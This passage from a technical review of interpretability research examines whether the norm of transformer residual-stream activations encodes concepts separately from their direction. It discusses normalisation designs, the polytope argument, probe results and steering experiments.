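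The models always output the token with the highest logit, so shrinking every logit by the same factor could not have caused these switches. The switches could have come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, or from a constant that the model adds after normalisation, such as LayerNorm's shift, which doesn't shrink with everything else.

Entropy neurons are also unlikely to be the cause of the change in confidence after post-training, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) still cites the work by Stolfo and colleagues as an account of how models calibrate their predictions.

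### Where normalisation sits in the network

The indirect route depends on the pre-norm design, in which the skip connection bypasses normalisation. The original transformer used post-norm instead, which normalises the sum after each block:

new h = Norm(h + F(h))

This resets the residual stream's length every time, so a difference in norm can't carry over to later blocks. With RMSNorm and nonzero gains, two activations in such a stream that share a direction must also have the same length, though the gains can make activations longer in some directions than in others.

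Some models, such as Gemma 2, use sandwich norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each block. Dynamic Tanh instead replaces normalisation with the function tanh(αx), applied to each entry x, where α is learned. If α = 1, doubling an entry from 0.5 to 1 raises the result from 0.46 to 0.76, so the block's input still depends on the activation's magnitude.

| Design | Does a block's input depend on the stream's norm? | Can the norm affect later directions? |
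|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | no | yes, by changing how far each write turns the stream |
| Post-norm | no, the stream has a standard size | no, each block resets it |
| Sandwich norm | no | yes, as in pre-norm |
| Dynamic Tanh | yes | yes |
| NAG | no | no, it only sets the output temperature |

A finding about norm in one of these designs may therefore not hold in another, even if the models have similar sizes and training data.

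### The polytope argument

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) gave a general reason to doubt that a direction has the same meaning at every magnitude. Each ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary, and the neurons in a stack of layers divide activation space into many convex regions, called polytopes. Within one region, the rest of the network computes a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant).

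Biases move most of the boundaries away from the origin, so a ray from the origin can cross many of them. Scaling an activation can therefore move it into a region where the network computes a different function. For example, the output of the two-neuron detector for A, ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1), rises with x until x reaches 1, where the second neuron switches on, and then falls.

Black and colleagues multiplied the activations in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by different factors and recorded the predicted class. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The new class was often, but not always, related to the old one. They concluded that a direction has a stable meaning only within some range of lengths, which they called a "distribution of validity".

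They predicted that the class would change where the boundaries between regions were dense, but the evidence only partly supported this. When they scaled activations down, they found a dense band of boundaries about halfway to the origin. The band appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, the class often changed even though there were few boundaries.

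An affine function alone can change the predicted class, so the change doesn't require a boundary. If the score for "cougar" is 5 + x and the score for "cheetah" is 1 + 2x, the cheetah score overtakes the cougar score at x = 4 within a single region. The experiment also used lengths well outside the normal range, as Black and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that InceptionV1 is sensitive to scale, but not that it uses scale to distinguish cougars from cheetahs in ordinary photographs. In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found directions that mostly kept one meaning across many regions.

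Nanda objected that transformers apply LayerNorm every time they read from the residual stream. This rescaling doesn't change what a feature represents if the feature is a direction, but it could move the activation out of the feature's region if the feature is a polytope. The scaling factor also depends on every feature present at that position, so it would be hard for the model to control. Nanda expected this to push transformers strongly towards meaningful directions.

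The authors agreed that this was reasonable but said a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passed through the origin, for example, each polytope would extend outwards without limit and amount to a set of directions. They added that each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, and that they hadn't thought much about LayerNorm in this context. Nanda replied that the direction view doesn't require a linear network, because nonlinear steps can turn one set of meaningful directions into another.

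For a single MLP block, Nanda's objection is correct about the length of the whole activation. With the gain and shift absorbed into the block's weights, normalisation places every input on a sphere. Activations that share a direction all land on the same point of that sphere, so scaling an activation can't move it across the boundaries between the block's regions.

The polytope argument still applies to a single feature's coefficient, because changing it moves the activation across the sphere. In the earlier example with R = 10, A and B have values of 0.10 and 0.29 after rescaling, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.2 responds only to B. The argument also applies to the whole activation over several blocks, because the skip connection lets h and 2h develop different directions, which can put them in different regions of a later block.

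Removing LayerNorm makes some analyses easier. In GPT-2 Small, it made a standard method for estimating each attention head's direct effect on the output exact, down from an average error of about 49% in the original model. But without LayerNorm, a block divides all activations by the same constant, so it is no longer guaranteed to treat activations that differ only in norm alike. Baroni and colleagues found that first-token norms in the altered GPT-2 Medium stayed between about 300 and 500, close to those at other positions. They penalized uneven norms during training, but norms also became more even in experiments without the penalty.

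## Evidence from transformer residual streams

Two studies from 2026 separate the norm of residual-stream activations from their direction and measure what each contributes. In both, direction contains most of the information that the researchers tested for, but changing the norm can still damage a model's output. Neither study looked for two concepts that share a direction, so the results limit what the norm could encode in a transformer but don't rule out magnitude coding.

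### Probes on direction and on norm

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It uses four datasets, each with two classes: TruthfulQA (true and false answers), CivilComments (toxic and non-toxic comments), and SST-2 and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews).

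For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw activation h, one on h divided by its norm, and one on the norm alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven models.

| Dataset | Raw activation | Unit-length activation | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| SST-2 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 50.3 |
| CivilComments | 79.0 | 78.9 | 51.3 |
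| IMDB | 84.9 | 84.8 | 52.2 |

For every model and dataset, the unit-length probe scored within 0.9 points of the raw probe. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, with the highest score from Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. Guessing would score about 50%. If each test set had 200 examples, guessing would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so one score of 58% among 28 probes would not be surprising.

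The result concerns only the norm of the whole activation. As the previous section showed, rescaling an activation to unit length does not remove a difference in one feature's coefficient if other features are active. A concept that depended on such a difference would count as directional in this study, so the finding that concepts are "primarily angular" is compatible with magnitude coding in individual coefficients.

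### How much norms vary

If every activation in a layer had the same norm, the norm could not encode anything. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the norms vary using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The table shows this coefficient three quarters of the way through each model, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
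|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token accounts for much of the variation in activation norm among prompt tokens. In a 100-token prompt, a first token with 100 times the norm of the others would by itself produce a coefficient of variation of about 495%. After the first few tokens, the variation at each position is steadier.

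Gemma's norms vary much more, even at the last prompt token, with variation ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the extra normalisation that Gemma 2 applies to each block's output. Yet probes that used only Gemma's norms scored no higher than 52%, so norms can vary widely without reflecting the concept a researcher is testing.

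The small variation in the other models limits how far apart two common concepts can lie. If two equally common concepts had norms r₁ and r₂, with r₂ the larger, and nothing else affected the norm, the coefficient of variation would be

(r₂ − r₁) / (r₂ + r₁)

If two equally common concepts shared a direction and their activations had norms in a ratio of 1:3, the coefficient of variation of the norms would be 50%. The 8% measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would allow the longer activation to be at most 17% longer than the shorter one. This limit doesn't apply to rare concepts. A concept that occurred in one text out of 1,000 could triple the norm and still produce a coefficient of variation of 6.3%.

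*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* argues from geometry that a model has to separate its functions by direction, because vectors with many entries tend to have nearly equal norms. If the entries were independent and normally distributed, the coefficient of variation of the norm would be about 1/√(2d), where d is the number of entries. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 entries, that gives 1.1%, but the measured value is 8–9%. Norms in real models therefore vary several times more than the paper assumes, and in Gemma-2-9B almost 50 times more.

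### Rescaling activations during steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by moving its activations towards the direction of a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva computed such a direction, s, from 256 pairs of contrasting texts. They subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for the other and scaled the result to unit length. They then replaced each activation, whose norm was r, with

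β·r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v)

where v is the unit vector along the part of the original activation that is orthogonal to s. The number γ sets the cosine similarity between the new activation and the concept direction, while β changes only the norm. They made this change at one layer, at every token position.

The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the task score as the average change in percentage points across the four datasets. On the two sentiment datasets, for example, the score is based on how often the model produces positive text.

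| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task score, β = 0.9 | Task score, β = 1 | Task score, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +2.03 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.53 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.65 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +2.34 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8 but changed the task score by only 1.4 points. The norm thus affected fluency far more than it affected the target concept. Even after this reduction, however, perplexity was 84 times its normal level, so the model was still badly broken. At γ = 0.3, where steering already has most of its effect on the task, the same lengthening changed perplexity by about 1%, so the norm made a large difference only once steering had severely damaged the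 model.

The study also compares rotating an activation with adding a multiple of s until the cosine similarity reaches γ. Both methods give the same direction, but if the activation starts orthogonal to s and γ is 0.7, addition makes it 40% longer. At high γ, addition gave lower perplexity and better scores on a general-knowledge test than rotation did. Task scores were similar on average.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can express the concept without crowding out other information. But the next block receives a normalised input, in which the concept and everything else have the same shares whatever β is. The effect more likely comes from the vectors that later blocks add, which change the direction of a longer activation less. If strong steering makes these vectors disrupt the text, lengthening the activation would weaken that disruption,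 and the norm would not need to store any concept.

The experiment could also miss a second concept on the same ray. Its values of β change the norm by at most 20%, which would be too little to move an activation from a concept at norm 10 to another at norm 30. And the tests measured only perplexity, general knowledge, truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. A switch between two unrelated concepts might raise the perplexity, but none of these scores would identify the switch.

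The task scores also rise and then fall as γ increases. The perplexities suggest that the scores fall because the model stops producing coherent text, which is a simpler explanation than one concept giving way to another at a higher coefficient.

### Rotating and rescaling by the same distance

A small rotation and a small rescaling can move an activation by very different distances, which makes their effects hard to compare. Vardhan and Sai Teja, in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched these distances. For a chosen distance δ, they either multiplied the activation by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, picking the sign at random, or rotated it in a random direction by an angle of

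arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

If the norm is 20 and δ is 5, rescaling changes the norm to 15 or 25, while rotation turns the activation by 14° and leaves its norm at 20.

The experiment changed activations at every token position in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers. It measured loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. It also tested grammar on 200 pairs of sentences that differ in subject-verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The unchanged model had a loss of 4.1 and an accuracy of 89.5%.

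| Distance δ | Rotation angle at norm 20 | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Agreement accuracy, rescaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3° | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 14° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 29° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 44° | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At δ = 1, rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. At δ = 2, this ratio was higher in Pythia-1.4B (56.8) than in the smaller model (23.2). Rescaling had the larger effect on agreement, reducing accuracy by 20.4 points at δ = 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Vardhan and Sai Teja conclude that direction mainly determines which tokens attend to which, while the norm affects how intensively the model processes syntax.

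At δ = 5, rotation raised the loss from 4.1 to 7.9, increasing perplexity from about 61 to 2,600. It is surprising that such a damaged model still assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 88% of agreement pairs. Perhaps rotation made both sentences in a pair less probable by similar amounts, so the grammatical one usually remained more probable.

Rescaling could have changed which sentence in a pair was more probable without affecting any information about grammar. Lengthening activations may not do the same damage as shortening them, so if the two sentences received different random signs, the signs could have determined which one became more probable. Using the same sign for both sentences would test this explanation.

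With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 69% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the pairs all test one grammatical construction. The experiment also changed every position at once, so we can't tell whether the norm of the subject noun, the verb or some other token matters.

The rotations are also random. An activation with 1,024 entries can move in 1,023 independent directions at right angles to itself, so few random rotations will match a change the model would make between two concepts. The loss results are therefore good evidence that small changes of direction matter more than small changes of norm, but they don't show where the model stores particular concepts. At the largest distances, the two kinds of change are no longer distinct, because scaling down an activation of norm 15 by a distance of δ = 20 reverses its direction.

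### Restoring parts of the computation

Vardhan and Sai Teja then tried to trace how these changes increased the loss. They stored the attention outputs from an undisturbed run and inserted them into a run with rotated or rescaled activations. This removed 28.4% of the loss increase from rotation and 15.2% of the increase from rescaling. In Pythia-1.4B, it removed 23.8% of the increase from rotation and 2.0% of the increase from rescaling. Inserting the stored outputs of the normalisation layers in layers 8 to 15 of the smaller model instead removed more of the increase from rescaling (29.9%) than from rotation (13.7%).

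These percentages are shares of different totals, because rotation did about five times as much damage as rescaling. Restoring the normalisation outputs lowered the loss by 0.49 after rotation and by 0.20 after rescaling.

The second repair also doesn't show that blocks respond directly to the norm. Attention and MLP blocks receive only normalised activations, so restoring those activations restores everything the blocks write in these layers. The remaining 70% of the damage from rescaling must have passed along the skip connection to later layers. The 30% that the repair removed came from blocks whose normalised inputs had changed. Since normalisation cancels a pure change of norm, the rescaled activations must have already begun to differ in direction, which fits the indirect route described in the previous section.

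### A reversal in TinyLlama

The pattern did not hold in every model. In OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm as Pythia does, rotation at δ = 2 raised the loss 32.7 times as much as rescaling, but restoring attention outputs helped more after rescaling (34.4%) than after rotation (27.0%). In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Sai Teja suspect the type of normalisation is responsible.

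That explanation is doubtful, because RMSNorm cancels a change of scale just as LayerNorm does. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* also found that direction mattered more than magnitude in eighteen models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, which all use RMSNorm.

The same distance may have been a larger change relative to TinyLlama's activation norms. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that average norms in GPT-J and Pythia models were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in a Llama model at the layers it studied. If TinyLlama's activations had a norm of 2, then changing their direction with δ = 2 would rotate them by 60°, while changing their magnitude by the same distance would either double them or reduce them to zero. Setting an activation to zero also removes its direction,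 so it could easily do more damage than the rotation. Setting δ to a fixed percentage of each model's activation norm would show whether the reversal remains.

### What the norm tracks

The norm is most clearly related to token position. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations on the first token largely to one layer, whose MLP amplifies them to hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens. Norms also grew with depth in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, where the average rose over the five layers studied by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

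A few very long activations can distort the analysis of all the others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction contained 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Excluding the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A sparse autoencoder trained on that Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

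TopK SAEs also split the dominant direction among several latents, and the split differed between training runs. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run. Adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients raised the share of latents with a match from 6% to 95%. A researcher who found several latents partly aligned with one direction might take them for several concepts, even if the training objective caused the split.

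Token frequency affects the residual stream's norm at the start of the network. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of the entries in its embedding. Rarer tokens tend to have a larger variance, which usually means a larger norm. Token frequency can still be read from the embeddings after LayerNorm makes their norms nearly equal, so their directions also contain it.

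*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that in five of the eight models it studied, a few dimensions with unusually large values directly favoured frequent tokens. These values increase the activation's norm, but their effect depends on which dimensions are large, so two activations with the same norm could favour different tokens. The finding is therefore evidence about individual coordinates, not the length of the whole vector.

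Vardhan and Sai Teja found that words deeper in a sentence's parse tree had slightly larger norms, with a correlation of 0.142, which accounts for only 2% of the variance. Rescaling the activations reduced the correlation by 75%, while rotating them reduced it by 11%. This difference is largely a result of the method, because rescaling changes the norms randomly and rotation leaves them unchanged. It doesn't show that the model uses the norm to find a word's place in the tree. Parse depth can also vary with word class and position, and either could explain such a small correlation.

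The evidence on uncertainty is even weaker. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye et al., 2026) recorded norms and output entropy while four models answered TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Mean norm | Mean change in activation between tokens | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 6,420 | 1,601 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 567 | 303 | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 137 | 68 | 0.124 |
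| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 10 | 0.570 |

Adeseye and colleagues associate larger changes between tokens with greater uncertainty, mainly because Gemma has the highest values for both. But Llama has the smallest changes and the second-highest entropy. As a percentage of the mean norm, the changes are smallest in Gemma (25%) and largest in Llama (74%). Comparing four models with such different scales also can't show whether a larger norm accompanies uncertainty within a single model.

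The best evidence that models use the norm is for confidence, because researchers changed the output of entropy neurons and observed the effect on the model's predictions. For token frequency and parse depth, the evidence is only that the norm varies with them, which could be a side effect that the model never uses.

### Whether the norm adds information once direction is fixed

The norm distinguishes two concepts on one ray only if it helps identify the concept when the direction is already known. The conditional mutual information I(C; r | u) measures this as the amount by which learning the norm r reduces uncertainty about the concept C, given the direction u. A norm-only probe tests how well the norm predicts the concept without the direction, and its result can differ completely from the conditional measure.

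Suppose "violin" and "gravel" share one ray, while "cello" and "sand" share another. The four concepts are equally common and have these norms:

| | Instrument | Material |
|---|---|---|
| First ray | violin, 10 | gravel, 30 |
| Second ray | cello, 30 | sand, 10 |

Each norm occurs once among the instruments and once among the materials, and each ray contains one instrument and one material. A probe given only the norm would therefore score 50%, as would a probe given only the unit-length vector. Norm and direction together identify the class every time.

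Comparing probes on raw and unit-length activations is more informative. In this example, a linear probe on raw activations could classify three of the four concepts correctly, which is 25 points better than the unit-length probe. Aparin and Gaintseva found differences of less than one point, which is good evidence that the norm adds almost nothing to a linear readout of truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity.

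A more flexible readout might still use the norm. A linear probe's score for a raw activation is

w·h + b = r·(w·u) + b

so the norm can only change how the directional term compares with the constant b. A network with several layers could combine norm and direction in other ways, as long as it had first turned the difference in norm into a difference in direction.

A norm-only probe can fail even when the norm alone determines whether a text contains the concept. Suppose half of the texts contain the concept and have activations of norm 20, while the rest are split equally between norms 10 and 30. Both classes have an average norm of 20, so logistic regression, a common type of linear probe, gives the norm no weight and gets 50% accuracy. The best single threshold would reach 75%, and two thresholds would reach 100%. Training the probe on which of several ranges each norm falls into would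 avoid this problem.

The three concepts tested were also unlikely candidates for magnitude coding. Sentiment and toxicity are broad and common, and a model with thousands of dimensions can easily give each its own direction. The small recurrent networks that learned an onion code had far fewer dimensions. In a transformer, rare concepts that seldom occur together would be more likely to share a ray, but they would hardly affect a probe trained to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

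Vardhan and Sai Teja made a similar comparison for parts of speech, but their results are inconsistent. In the main experiment, a probe's accuracy was 82.3% on full activations, 81.6% on unit-length activations and 29.7% on the norm alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In a second analysis, averaged over seven layers, the figures were 91.6%, 79.9% and 26.1%. The unit-length results are similar, but keeping the norm added less than one percentage point in the main experiment and almost 12 in the second analysis.

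Even the larger gap might not come from information in the norm. Rescaling an activation from norm 20 to norm 1 makes every entry 20 times smaller. The probe then needs weights 20 times as large to produce the same scores, so it may fit worse if training penalises large weights. Rescaling every activation to norm 20 instead of 1 would remove the differences in norm without creating this disadvantage.

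Worse model performance after an activation is rescaled doesn't show that its magnitude distinguishes concepts, because changing the norm alters the effect of what later layers add to the residual stream, whatever the activation represents. It would be stronger evidence if lengthening the activation for a violin made the model treat it as gravel, with no intermediate concept at the norms in between.

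There appears to be no published example of two concepts in a language model that share a direction but differ in norm. Neither Aparin and Gaintseva nor Vardhan and Sai Teja report such a pair. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because few experiments could have found one. Methods based on cosine similarity ignore the norm, and the probes in both studies combine activations from many directions instead of comparing activations along the same direction.
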